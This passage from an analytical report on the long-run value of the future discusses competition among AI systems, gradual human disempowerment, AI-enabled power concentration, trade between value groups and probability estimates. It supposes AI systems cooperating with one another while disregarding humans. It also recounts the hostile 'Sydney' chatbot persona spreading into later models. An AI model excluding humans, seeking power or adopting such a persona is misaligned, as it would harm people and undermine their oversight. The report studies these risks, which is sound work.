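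He recognises that this depends on circumstances that AI could change. Cooperation is less beneficial if one competitor becomes stronger than all the others combined. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't calculate the consequences of every theft, whereas an AI system might calculate exactly when stealing would benefit it. AI systems might also monitor one another so well that they didn't need trust, or merge into a single mind instead of learning to live together.

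Several critics replied that cooperation doesn't have to include everyone. AI systems could be very considerate to one another and still treat humans the way humans have treated most other animals. One critic noted that companies already have reputations and keep agreements, but a world of companies with no people in them would be dead. Another said that someone who cooperates purely for advantage, unlike a real friend, will betray an ally as soon as the advantage disappears.

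Suppose a powerful company can either seize a neighbour's land, worth $10 million, or trade with the neighbour for a profit of $1 million a year. At 5% interest, that profit is worth $20 million if it continues forever, so the company prefers to trade. If new machines cut the profit to $100,000 a year, trading is worth only $2 million, and the company does better by taking the land. It then has no selfish reason to respect the neighbour's welfare, even though nothing about that welfare has changed.

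Millidge answered that competition can produce goodness and did in human evolution, but that he never meant it always does. He agreed that AI systems' cooperation might exclude humans and might not lead to values that humans would consider good. This concession makes his argument a much weaker reason to expect a near-best future by default. The argument still makes a completely barren future less likely, since competition can sustain variety and cooperation, but it gives little reason to expect the particular values that a narrow target would require.

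Carlsmith also warns against trusting competition just because it produced us. He imagines a small fish that creates a medium-sized fish, which can then create a big one. The medium-sized fish could reason that making bigger fish has worked out well so far, since the process produced it, but the big fish would eat it. People can likewise be glad that competition produced humans without wanting it to produce whatever comes next.

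### Gradual disempowerment

People might lose control of the future without any AI system trying to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human labour. That dependence may matter more than deliberate influence, but it is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

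For more than a century, about 60% of US output has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. People therefore earn much of the money that determines what companies produce. If AI systems did the work, most people would lose their main source of income, and businesses would have less reason to make what people wanted. A company that insisted on human supervision of every decision would fall behind one that let AI systems decide faster. Workers would also have less reason to learn skills that AI was about to replace, which would speed up the shift to AI labour.

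Culture could move away from human interests in a similar way. Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that wrote, shared and consumed most of the world's media could keep such an idea alive. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example, which did little harm, of a pattern that spread partly because machines reproduce it easily. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing became training data for later models, and even models from other companies could easily slip into the same character.

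Each change can also weaken the defences against the others. For example, voters could ask the government to protect their incomes, but companies that profited from automation could spend some of that money on changing policy and public opinion. In a mild outcome, people might be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. In a severe one, they might be unable to afford land, energy or food because AI systems could use the same resources more profitably.

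Gradual disempowerment is mainly a race that harms everyone. Hardly anybody wants people to lose control, but any company or country that holds back alone may lose to one that doesn't. Gradual disempowerment could also give bad values an advantage. Suppose people own 90% of all capital and spend three percentage points of its annual return, while AI-run companies with no human owners hold the other 10% and reinvest everything. People would own about 31% after 100 years and about 2% after 200, though they could be much richer than today throughout.

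People wouldn't necessarily lose control if they lost their jobs to AI. Carlsmith distinguishes who does the work from whose values it serves. Parents can hire a guard to protect their children without being good at fighting themselves, and people might similarly have AI systems compete on their behalf, then use the proceeds as they wished. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could supervise AI labour closely enough, because it would be too fast, extensive and complicated to follow. They think aligning each AI system with its owner would help but wouldn't be enough, since owners who wanted to stay competitive would still have to hand more and more decisions to AI.

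*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one possible chain of events in which capable AI becomes widely used, people lose their jobs, and they eventually can't afford what they need to survive. It recommends managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. A guaranteed income could prevent the last step, but people who lived on it would still depend on whoever paid it, so they could be comfortable and have no power.

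*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people slowly lose power. That assumption is questionable, because millions of people who had lost their incomes might strike, riot or elect a government that banned the technology. An interruption could let people regain control, but it could also make a frightened government rely more on AI for policing and defence. The argument for gradual disempowerment therefore identifies a strong pressure, but doesn't show that the process would be smooth or that people couldn't stop it.

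### The cost of restraining competition

If some values have a built-in advantage, people who want a near-best future may have to stop those values from gaining power. This would be easiest before anyone who holds them becomes strong. Carlsmith told ForeCast that a coalition of everyone else might stop them, much as countries now cooperate to contain a dangerous state. But he dislikes the word "locust" because it makes a whole class of beings sound like pests, and because most real agents would only partly fit the description. He would rather include them in a bargain wherever possible.

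Assadi is also disturbed by how much control this might require. Authorities might have to limit who could settle space, reproduce, build weapons or create new kinds of minds. He warns that a world government strong enough to do this could become a permanent tyranny, because it would have no rivals to outperform it and its citizens would have no foreign country to compare it with. It could also stop people from discovering that their present values were wrong, which would lock in a mediocre future, as competition might.

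The restrictions would have to be more severe if more kinds of values had an advantage. Market economies already ban theft and violence while leaving people free to compete in most other ways. If only a few extreme values could outgrow the rest, a similarly narrow ban might be enough. But if every group gained a little by caring slightly less about others, the authorities would have to interfere with almost everything people did.

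## How many people must be right and act on it?

Competition doesn't reliably put people with good values in charge, so it matters how many such people a near-best future would need. The number varies enormously between routes to such a future. Power also matters more than headcount, since a person who controls a millionth of the world's resources counts for as much as 8,000 people with average shares.

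### Could self-interest do it alone?

The least demanding possibility is that nobody has to care about the good. Adam Smith observed that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker, not to their benevolence. Forethought extends his point to wealth in general. Hardly anyone tried to make the whole world rich, but it is vastly richer than it was a few centuries ago because people could make money for themselves and their families by working and trading. If people came to know what was good for them, pursuing it might make the future good in the same way.

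This could work if two assumptions hold. The first is that the value of a future is the total welfare of everyone in it and nothing else. The second is that people can tell an experience is good just by having it. Pain seems to work this way, because it is hard to imagine being in agony while believing that you aren't in pain. If goodness works the same way, anyone who had the best kind of experience would recognise it and want more. Selfish people would then fill the world with much the same experiences as people who were trying to do good.

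Forethought sees some merit in both assumptions but thinks nobody should be confident of either. Even if both are true, people have little selfish reason to create beings with good lives. A baker feeds customers because they can pay, but people who don't exist yet can't pay anyone to create them. Someone might create digital minds to live off their earnings, but if one kind earned $100 a year and had a wonderful life, while another earned $101 and felt almost nothing, a purely selfish owner would create the second. On the total view this would be a huge loss, because most achievable value lies in lives that nobody has created yet.

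The best experiences might also be open only to other kinds of mind. A bat can't find out what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat, and people may likewise be unable to have the best experiences without ceasing to be themselves. They could create other beings to have those experiences, but they would gain nothing themselves. One reply is that personal identity may be loose enough for people to turn into such beings and still count as themselves. Another is that people who reflected might stop caring about identity. But if they don't care who has an experience, they are no longer acting out of self-interest.

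Without the two assumptions, self-interest is an even less reliable guide. The beauty of an untouched landscape might be valuable without being good for anyone in particular, so nobody would have a selfish reason to protect it. On some egalitarian views, making well-off people better off can make the world worse by increasing inequality. People might also not want what is good for them. If hedonism is true, the best thing a person could do for herself might be to become a machine for producing pleasure, and she could reasonably refuse.

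The comparison with wealth is misleading because what makes a life good is much less obvious than what money is useful for. Self-interest may not even be the best way to produce wealth. A species whose members worked for the wealth of the whole, as termites work for the colony, might eventually have produced far more than self-interested people have.

### Goods that are useful for almost any aim

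People might also produce good things without aiming to. Whatever future people want, they will probably need knowledge and engineering, and they will probably spread life and complex systems and satisfy many of their own preferences. If some of these things are good in themselves, they will make the future better even if people value them only as a means to something else.

But people who want something only because it is useful tend to stop once they have enough. In Forethought's example, Alice wants to own as many books as possible, while Bob buys books because he likes to be well-read. Alice will end up with far more, including many she never opens. Likewise, a civilization that valued knowledge only for building better ships might stop doing research once its ships were as fast as physics allows, even if most of the value of knowledge lay in questions with no practical use.

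The correct view might also place the most value on something that isn't useful, or imply that a useful thing is bad. For example, if untouched nature has great value, any engineering that replaces it is partly a loss. Useful goods are a fair reason to expect the future to be much better than nothing. But the future would be near-best only if the things that help people achieve their aims were also the best things to have, in roughly the amounts people happened to need.

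Sailors who care only about their pay usually reach the right island because their employer chose it. If nobody aims at the good, something else must tie people's rewards to it, and neither self-interest nor usefulness seems to tie them closely enough.

### What a minority starts with

The next possibility is that a few people hold the correct moral view and use most of their resources to act on it. Forethought's lower limit of one in a million would be about 8,000 people in today's population. With average shares of power, they would control 20,000 of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. That would be plenty if the correct view were easy to satisfy and nobody did anything terrible with the rest. If the correct view is linear in resources, those galaxies would provide only 0.0001% of achievable value.

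Trade can multiply this share, because people who are easily satisfied will sell distant galaxies for little in return. But the minority will have to bid against everyone else who wants as many galaxies as possible, so its share of people with linear preferences matters more than its share of all people.

Forethought's rough guess is that if 1 in *N* people is altruistic when the bargaining happens, altruists will make up about 10 in *N* of the people with roughly linear preferences of any kind. If all the altruists have linear preferences, this implies that about a tenth of all people do. The other nine-tenths are easier to satisfy, so if they sold all their distant galaxies, everyone with linear preferences would have about ten times their original share.

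| Altruists among all people | Altruists among people with linear preferences |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.001% |

On this guess, about 5% of people would have to be right for the future to be near-best, unless they could also gain from hybrid goods. The table counts all altruists, even though they disagree. If 1 person in 100 were altruistic but only a tenth of the altruists held the correct view, those who held it would get 1% of the distant galaxies, not 10%.

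Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* gives a much more hopeful model, which it credits to MacAskill. It divides people with power into three groups. "Bodhisattvas" have the correct values and want to fill the universe with flourishing beings of many kinds. "Rivals" also want as much of the universe as possible, but for something incompatible. "Easygoers" care about the Milky Way and perhaps a few nearby galaxies. At an auction of space resources, the easygoers bid up the price of what is close to home, and the other two groups divide the rest. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals with equal resources, the future achieves this fraction of its potential value:

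*B* ÷ (*B* + *R*)

If 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and another 1 in 10,000 is a rival who wants distant galaxies for something else, the bodhisattvas get about half of everything, and the future is near-best. Forethought's other guess implies that about 1 person in 10 has linear preferences, rather than 2 in 10,000, so the same bodhisattvas would get only 0.1%. How many people must be right therefore depends mainly on how many rivals they have.

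The hopeful model fits people as they are now. Once people are immensely rich, rivals are likely to be much more common than bodhisattvas, so the model's result may depend on people bargaining before then. Forethought accepts that a few bodhisattvas would achieve little if more than a tenth of the people with power were rivals.

It also estimates how common bodhisattvas are by multiplying three guesses. Between 0.1% and 50% of people would be committed enough to use most of their resources to do the most good. Of those, 10–50% would reflect in the right way, and 1–100% of that group would have started with the right intuitions. Multiplying the low guesses gives 1 person in a million, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 4. The geometric mean of these two results is about 1 in 2,000. The range is too wide to be very informative, and the last guess depends on the unsettled question of whether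 people with different starting points would reach the same values.

A small minority could also become a large one before the bargaining starts. Patient altruists who own 1% of all wealth could own most of it after a few centuries if their savings and values lasted that long.

### A majority or a single ruler

If people who hold the correct view and act on it have more than half of all power, they may not need trade. On a linear view, people who control half of the galaxies and use them in the best way achieve half of all possible value, which is just enough for a near-best future. They still have to avoid destructive races and early lock-in, and if bads weigh much more than goods, they also have to stop the other half from doing serious harm.

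A society might need fewer people who are right about everything if it decides moral questions one at a time. Suppose a near-best future depends on five independent questions, and 80% of people are right about each. Only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%) will be right about all five. If each person controls a share of the galaxies, only that third will use their share in the best way. But if everyone votes on each question separately and follows the results, the majority will be right every time. This works only if most people are right about each question and vote for what they think is right rather than what they want.

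At the other extreme, one person might be enough if he had all the power and reflected well. MacAskill says that even some people with quite anti-realist views find this plausible.

But if reflection is reliable enough to justify trusting one ruler, it also makes concentrating power mostly unnecessary. Suppose 90% of people would come to hold the correct view and act on it. A ruler chosen at random would then have a 90% chance of being right and a 10% chance of wasting nearly everything. If everyone had equal power instead, people who were right would almost certainly hold 90% of it, and no one person's mistake could ruin the future. A sole ruler's one remaining advantage would be having no rivals to race or fight.

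### What happens when few people hold power

Advanced AI could make a single ruler a real possibility. In November 2026, Stefan Torges warned in Forethought's newsletter that unconstrained control over powerful enough AI could give one person or a small group a decisive advantage over everyone else. One reason, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, is that large projects have always needed many people who believed their work was at least acceptable, whereas a small group with a large AI workforce wouldn't need to persuade anyone.

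Suppose 1% of people hold the correct view and would act on it, and rulers are chosen at random. With a single ruler, there is a 1% chance that one of these people holds all the power. With very many rulers, these people will almost certainly hold about 1% of the power. If value is proportional to the share of power they hold, the expected value is 1% of what is achievable, however many rulers there are.

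But if trade lets a small minority achieve more than its share, value rises quickly at first and then more slowly as the group's share grows. A simple way to model this is to set value equal to the square root of the share, so a group with 1% of power achieves 10% of the possible value and a group with 25% achieves half. If exactly one of ten rulers is right, the future is worth √0.1, or about 32%, of the possible value. The table shows the average over all possible draws.

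| Number of rulers | Chance that at least one is right | Expected value if proportional to share | Expected value with the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 8% |
| Very many | almost 100% | 1% | 10% |

A sole ruler who is wrong has nobody to trade with, so no resources go toward what the correct view recommends. Spreading power makes it more likely that someone who holds that view will have some power to bargain with. It can also help people jointly fund things they all value a little.

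The advantage disappears if the minority can't trade. Suppose the rulers decide everything by majority vote and ignore whoever loses. With very many rulers, the 1% who are right always lose, so the future is worth nothing according to the correct view. A single ruler would have a 1% chance of being right. Spreading power helps a minority only under rules that let it keep and trade what it has.

In the square-root example, very many rulers reliably achieve 10% of the possible value, while a sole ruler has a 1% chance of achieving all of it. Distributing power widely therefore has ten times the expected value. But it never reaches the 50% cut-off for a near-best future, so someone who cares only about reaching one would prefer a sole ruler. Expected value is the better guide, because a future just above the cut-off is barely better than one just below it.

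The model with bodhisattvas and rivals gives a similar result. If each group makes up 1 person in 10,000, the expected value is about 1% with 100 powerholders, 9% with 1,000 and 43% with 10,000. With more powerholders it levels off at 50%, because both groups are then almost certainly present and adding more people doesn't change the balance between them.

These calculations assume that the rulers' values are independent. Ten executives of the same AI company, or ten officials from the same government, may be much more alike than ten people picked at random. If they all think the same way, they are equivalent to one person picked at random, and the expected value in the square-root example falls from 3% back to 1%. This is a particular problem with coups, because the people who carry one out usually have a lot in common.

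Having more rulers is also riskier if any one of them could wreck everything, for example by setting off a chain reaction that destroyed the universe. If 1 person in a million would do that, the chance that at least one ruler would is about 1% with 10,000 rulers and 63% with a million. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could do this, since others would probably see it coming and prevent it. Weighing these effects together, Forethought suggests that the best number of rulers is between 10,000 and a million. It thinks the true figure is probably higher, because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to obtain it.

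### Who ends up in power?

According to 80,000 Hours, people who are willing to seize power are quite likely to have other bad traits, and even well-meaning rulers would be tempted to abandon other people's interests once nobody could hold them to account. If 1% of all people were right but only 0.1% of those who seize power were, the expected value under a sole ruler would be 0.1%, rather than the 1% expected if the ruler were chosen at random. In the square-root example, that is a hundredth of the value if power were widely distributed.

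Some evidence suggests that autocratic leaders differ in personality from other politicians. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (2020) compares 157 politicians who stood in 81 elections between 2016 and 2019. The researchers classed 14, including Vladimir Putin and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, as having autocratic tendencies. Scholars who studied each country's politics rated these 14 as less agreeable and less emotionally stable than the rest, and as more narcissistic, manipulative and lacking in remorse. The differences in the last three traits remained when the researchers compared the 14 only with other right-wing politicians.

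An average of only about six scholars rated each politician, and the scholars leaned slightly left. They also knew how the politicians had behaved in office, so their personality ratings may partly reflect what they thought of the politicians' policies. Everyone in the sample had stood for election, so the results are weak evidence about people who might take power with an army of machines. The results are consistent with the worry about who seizes power, but they can't show how much less likely such people are to hold the correct moral view.

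Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects*, tested the popular idea that well-intentioned dictators make their countries rich. According to Quartz, they studied 133 countries between 1858 and 2010 and found that autocrats who were good for growth were no more common than chance would predict, while many were bad for it. Christopher Blattman and his co-authors studied 179 countries between 1960 and 2010, according to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy. They found that when autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, regimes built around one person were mostly responsible. Autocracies in which parties, legislatures or armies constrained the leader grew about as fast as democracies.

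Growth is a poor measure of moral quality, and some of what held these rulers back might not apply to a ruler with advanced AI, who could have much better information and more competent administrators. But the findings count against the hope that removing the limits on a leader's power lets a wise one do more good, since on average it seems to have done the opposite.

A secure ruler might also behave better than past dictators. Much repression serves to keep the ruler in power, so one who could never lose power would have less reason for it, and with great wealth he could be generous at little cost to himself. He might also have taken power reluctantly, to stop others from racing to build unsafe AI. 80,000 Hours mentions these possibilities but doesn't find them compelling. At most, they suggest that a secure ruler would leave people comfortable. To reach a near-best future, he would also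 have to question his own values, and he might never have cause to, because everyone around him would depend on his favour and hesitate to tell him he was wrong. If a Roman emperor had held such power, Roman views on slavery might have become permanent.

Forethought thinks that having between 10 and 100 rulers instead of one would bring most of the benefit of having equals who can argue back. A somewhat larger group would be more likely to include someone who would champion a rare but important moral idea, or use AI to examine every moral view people have ever held. But more rulers would help only if they listened to one another, and they could instead avoid each other and talk only to flatterers.

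### What each route requires

The figures for trade in the table are rough, because they depend on guesses about how many people will have linear preferences.

| Route | Share of power that must be right and act on it | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | None | Only welfare counts, good experiences reveal their own goodness, people can have the best ones themselves, and they profit from creating enough good lives |
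| Goods useful for almost any aim | None | The most useful things are also the best things, in the amounts people need |
| Joint funding of a shared good | None has to put the good first, but many people must value it a little | People can bind one another to pay, and what they fund is close to the best use of resources |
| Trade, if the correct view is easy to satisfy | One in a million, or even less | The minority's property is secure, and few people carry out threats |
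| Trade, if the correct view is linear and most other people are easy to satisfy | About 5% on Forethought's guess, or far less if rivals are equally rare | Deals are enforceable, and the majority neither bans the best uses of distant galaxies nor minds them |
| Trade, if most views are linear | About half, or less with a very good hybrid good | The hybrid good costs the majority almost nothing and is worth at least half as much to the minority as the best use of the same resources |
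| Patient saving | Perhaps 1% at first | The savings and the savers' values survive for centuries, and nobody makes the permanent decisions before then |
| WAM-convergence | More than half | No early lock-in or destructive race, and little serious harm by the rest |
| A sole ruler | All of it, in one person | He looks for the correct view, finds it and acts on it, though nobody can make him |

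## Combining the answers into an estimate

Turning the requirements for each route into a forecast requires assigning probabilities to them. Those probabilities can be used to estimate both the chance that a surviving civilization reaches a near-best future and the expected fraction of achievable value, which is the average over all the futures that might follow survival, weighted by their likelihood.

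An expected fraction of 10% could mean a 10% chance of the best feasible future and otherwise a future with no value, or the certainty of a future a tenth as good as the best. These are equally good by the definition of the scale, but the chance of a near-best future is 10% in the first case and zero in the second.

A near-best future scores at least 0.5, so if no future scores below zero, the chance of a near-best future is at most twice the expected fraction.

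### Published estimates

MacAskill's figure is an expected fraction, given survival. It was below 1% when he wrote *What We Owe the Future*. According to Forethought, he raised it to close to 10% because of some of the arguments later set out in *Convergence and Compromise*, then lowered it slightly, to 5–10%, after analysing them in more depth. Under the ceiling just described, an estimate of 5–10% means the chance of a near-best future is at most 10–20%.

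MacAskill was most impressed by the possibility that a minority would come to hold the correct view and trade with everyone else. In his summary of the essay, he says this is enough to put the figure comfortably above 1%, but not to bring it near the maximum. He leaves out s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), which he calls "a big caveat", so his estimate is for a world without the worst outcomes.

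Few other people have given numbers. Forethought's model of bodhisattvas and rivals also gives expected values, but these follow from the model's assumptions and aren't meant as forecasts. One reader of the series argued that future people will be so different from us that we should expect the future to be neutral, which would mean an estimate of about zero. Another shared MacAskill's pessimism but was too unsure how to measure value to offer a number.

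Estimates of the chance of survival are much easier to find. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025) cites a 4% chance of extinction this century from the forecasting site Metaculus, a 1% chance from a survey of superforecasters, and Ord's 16% estimate for existential catastrophes of every kind.

The overall estimate is the chance of survival multiplied by the fraction of the best feasible future's value that survivors can be expected to achieve. With MacAskill's illustrative values of 80% and 10%, it is 8%. Guaranteeing survival would add 2 percentage points, while guaranteeing that survivors reached the best feasible future would add 72, or 36 times as much. Raising the expected fraction from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival. These figures compare how much is at stake in each problem, and MacAskill accepts that the quality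 of the future may be harder to improve than the chance of survival.

### A small probability tree

The tree below starts from survival. All its numbers are illustrations, and readers should replace them with their own.

| Question | Chance of yes |
|---|---|
| Do the best futures stay open, with no early lock-in, runaway competition or seizure of power? | 50% |
| If so, does WAM-convergence happen? | 10% |
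| If it doesn't, does a minority come to hold the correct view and act on it? | 40% |
| If so, does trade get that minority most of what it wants? | 30% |

Suppose that convergence leads to 80% of achievable value, successful trade to 60%, and every other path to an ordinary future worth 1%. The chance of convergence is 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%. The chance of successful trade is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 5.4%. The remaining 89.6% goes to ordinary futures. So:

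Chance of a near-best future = 5% + 5.4% = 10.4%

Expected fraction = (0.05 × 0.8) + (0.054 × 0.6) + (0.896 × 0.01) ≈ 8.1%

The result falls within MacAskill's range, but that doesn't support his estimate, because other equally defensible inputs would have given a different answer. The tree also leaves out joint funding, which could produce a near-best future even if no minority puts the good first.

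The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Input | Low and high values | Expected fraction | Chance of a near-best future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best futures stay open | 20% to 80% | 4% to 12% | 4% to 17% |
| WAM-convergence | 1% to 50% | 5% to 23% | 6% to 28% |
| A minority is right and acts on it | 10% to 80% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 16% |
| Trade succeeds | 10% to 80% | 6% to 13% | 7% to 19% |
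| Value of an ordinary future | 0.1% to 20% | 7% to 25% | 10% throughout |

WAM-convergence matters most for the chance of a near-best future. It depends on only one earlier condition, while trade depends on three, so a change in the chance of trade affects the total less. Convergence would matter most even without the wide range in the table. Adding 10 percentage points to its probability raises the expected fraction by 3.6 points, while adding 10 to any of the other three probabilities raises it by less than 1.5.

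The value of an ordinary future matters even more for the expected fraction, because about nine futures in ten are ordinary. If they were worth 11% instead of 1%, the expected fraction would rise by 9 points, while the chance of a near-best future wouldn't change. Two people could therefore agree about convergence, trade and lock-in and still give very different estimates of the expected fraction, because they disagree about how much an ordinary future is worth.

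### Ways to get the sum wrong

An early lock-in could defeat all four routes at once, so treating them as independent could overstate the chance that at least one works. Suppose each route has a 10% chance of working. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If they always succeeded or failed together, it would be only 10%.

Moorhouse points out that making the factors more correlated can also greatly improve the expected value of the future. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy model, the product of the five independent factors averages about 3%. If all five always took the same value, the product would average about 17%, even though no single factor would be better on average. The chance of a product above one half would rise from about 1 in 1,300 to 13%. MacAskill notes the uncomfortable implication that a single decision-maker would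 tend to get everything right or everything wrong. He feels torn about centralising power, though he starts with a strong leaning against it.

Survival and the quality of the future may not be independent either. MacAskill argues that if someone's efforts turn out to have prevented a catastrophe, they probably live in a badly run world, since a better-run one would have prevented it anyway. If the futures saved were worth 5% instead of 10%, guaranteeing survival in his example would add 1 point instead of 2. Larks, a commenter, replied that competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous but has also driven much of human progress, so a world under one authority might be safer but worse. MacAskill accepted the historical point with reservations, but thought it a very uncertain guide to a world with advanced AI.

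Counting a blocker twice makes the estimate too low. The same early lock-in could prevent both convergence and trade, so the tree includes it only once, at the start. Suppose someone thinks trade has a 60% chance of succeeding if the best futures stay open, but enters 30% to account for lock-in. The tree's first step already halves the chance for lock-in, so it gets halved twice. Entering 60% instead raises the expected fraction from 8% to 11%.

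Another mistake is to average scores across moral views. Someone might give a 10% chance to a view on which ordinary futures already achieve 90% of what is possible, and so add 9 points to the estimate. This assumes that a perfect score on the easily satisfied view matters as much as a perfect score on a view that values every galaxy. MacAskill calls that a big mistake, because the 0 to 100% range the two scales share is only notation.

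The toy model's most serious omission is negative outcomes. One critic of the series objects that every factor in the model lies between 0 and 1, so their product can never be negative, though it is easy to imagine a civilization that spreads suffering wildlife through space, mistreats digital minds or punishes wrongdoers far too harshly. Threats that people carry out are another source of negative value. MacAskill expects wild animals to be a tiny part of the future population, because digital minds could live in many more places and the Sun gives off about 2 billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. That makes the treatment of digital minds the larger worry. Moorhouse says he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they think such futures are very unlikely.

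Even a small chance of a terrible future can change the total. In draft work, MacAskill gives bads such as suffering about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods such as happiness. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a civilization produces as much suffering as the best feasible future would produce happiness. This subtracts 4 to 10 percentage points, so the tree's 8% falls to between 4% and −2%. Anyone who quotes 5–10% as the value of the future without the caveat is assuming that this subtraction is close to zero.

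### Acting as if people could converge

Forethought argues that a low estimate is not a reason to seek power. The argument for seeking power is that if hardly anyone else will ever share a person's idealised values, the future will be good by those values only to the extent that this person controls it. Forethought responds by comparing two worlds. In the first, beings who start with different values almost never converge. In the second, a fairly high share of humans, aliens and AI systems would come to hold the correct view and act on it. Forethought argues that people should mostly act as if they live in the second world, because they can achieve more there.

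Its example is someone with a billionth of all power in a world without convergence. The future is on track to achieve a hundred-millionth of what it would if that person controlled everything. A lifetime of successful power-seeking might multiply their power by 100, which would raise that fraction to a millionth.

Suppose convergence is possible, the chance of survival is 80%, and survivors can expect 10% of achievable value. Raising the chance of survival by 1 in 100,000 would gain 0.1 × 0.00001, which is also one part in a million. Forethought thinks someone who devoted their life to the problem could do better than that.

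This comparison leaves out how likely each world is. If the chance of broad convergence is only 10%, work that helps only in that world must achieve nine times as much to match power-seeking in the other world, which means each person must raise the chance of survival by about 1 in 11,000. If a field of 1,000 people together raised it by ten percentage points, each would contribute 1 in 10,000 on average, just enough to meet that threshold. In a field of 10,000 people with the same total effect, the average contribution would be 1 in 100,000, which is too small.

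The argument from stakes is weakest for those who could gain the most power, so it applies mainly to people who were unlikely to take over anyway. Someone who could go from a billionth of all power to a thousandth, perhaps by running a leading AI company, would gain 10,000 times as much in the world without convergence as the person in Forethought's example. Forethought allows for this exception and says there are probably other good arguments against seeking power.

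Forethought's second reason, which it calls much more debatable, is that MacAskill cares more about what happens if convergence is possible. If it isn't, he expects his own idealised values would be closer to common sense and less concerned with distant galaxies. This reason doesn't apply to someone who would want every galaxy either way. Both reasons affect what people should do about the possibility of convergence, but neither makes convergence more likely, so they can't justify a higher number in the tree.

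Shulman reached a similar conclusion in August 2025, in a comment on MacAskill and Moorhouse's *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025). If the value of the future depends on getting very many things right, he wrote, people who fix some of them will still get many others wrong. They might multiply the future's value by ten and only raise it from a ten-billionth of the best possible to a billionth. He thought it far more useful to prevent outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship with bizarre aims in a civilization that would otherwise converge on something excellent.

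MacAskill replied that this depends on how many factors have to go right. Shulman would be correct if there were 100, but might not be if there were only five. If five factors were each at one half, fixing one would raise the total only from 3% to 6%. If the other four were already right, fixing the last would raise it from 50% to 100%. People could also look for changes that improve all the factors together. He otherwise agreed with Shulman, but only where success is easy because people would converge. The point doesn't apply to moral views on which success is easy because they require little, since that would again compare percentages on different scales.

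### Improving the nearest future instead

A reader suggested to Moorhouse that if the best futures are so unlikely, people might do better to stop aiming at them. Moorhouse had compared reaching such a future to a ship reaching an island. The reader replied that society is already drifting through better and worse waters, and that the crew could improve the ship so that it reliably moves into better ones. The reader preferred this to aiming for the island because both approaches will probably miss it, but improving the ship also makes the voyage better.

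Moorhouse saw two worries in this. The first is that the plan with the highest chance of a great future may do worse on average than other plans, for example if it hands all power to one ruler in the hope of a good outcome. He found this fairly plausible, but said nobody was proposing to maximise that chance above all else. Asking whether an action makes great futures more likely is meant as a rule of thumb for finding actions with a high expected value. The second worry is that the action with the highest expected value may be a gamble that usually ends badly. Moorhouse was also sympathetic to this, and replied that the action with the highest expected value isn't always the right one. He hopes that in practice both approaches mostly recommend the same things, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power.

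The tree partly supports the reader's case. Raising the value of ordinary futures from 1% to 3% would add 1.8 percentage points to the expected fraction, while raising the chance of successful trade from 30% to 40% would add 1.1. But if ordinary futures were worth a millionth of what is possible, making them a thousand times better would add less than 0.1 points.

The two approaches can also conflict. The philosopher Gerald Gaus warned that the nearest improvement may lie in the opposite direction from the best outcome. Suppose every country could sign a permanent treaty that guaranteed a common-sense utopia on Earth and closed the rest of space forever. If that future were worth 3% of what is possible, signing would cut the expected value of the future from 8% of what is possible to 3%, though everyone alive might be delighted. If it were worth 10%, signing would be the better choice, even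 though it would end any chance of a near-best future.
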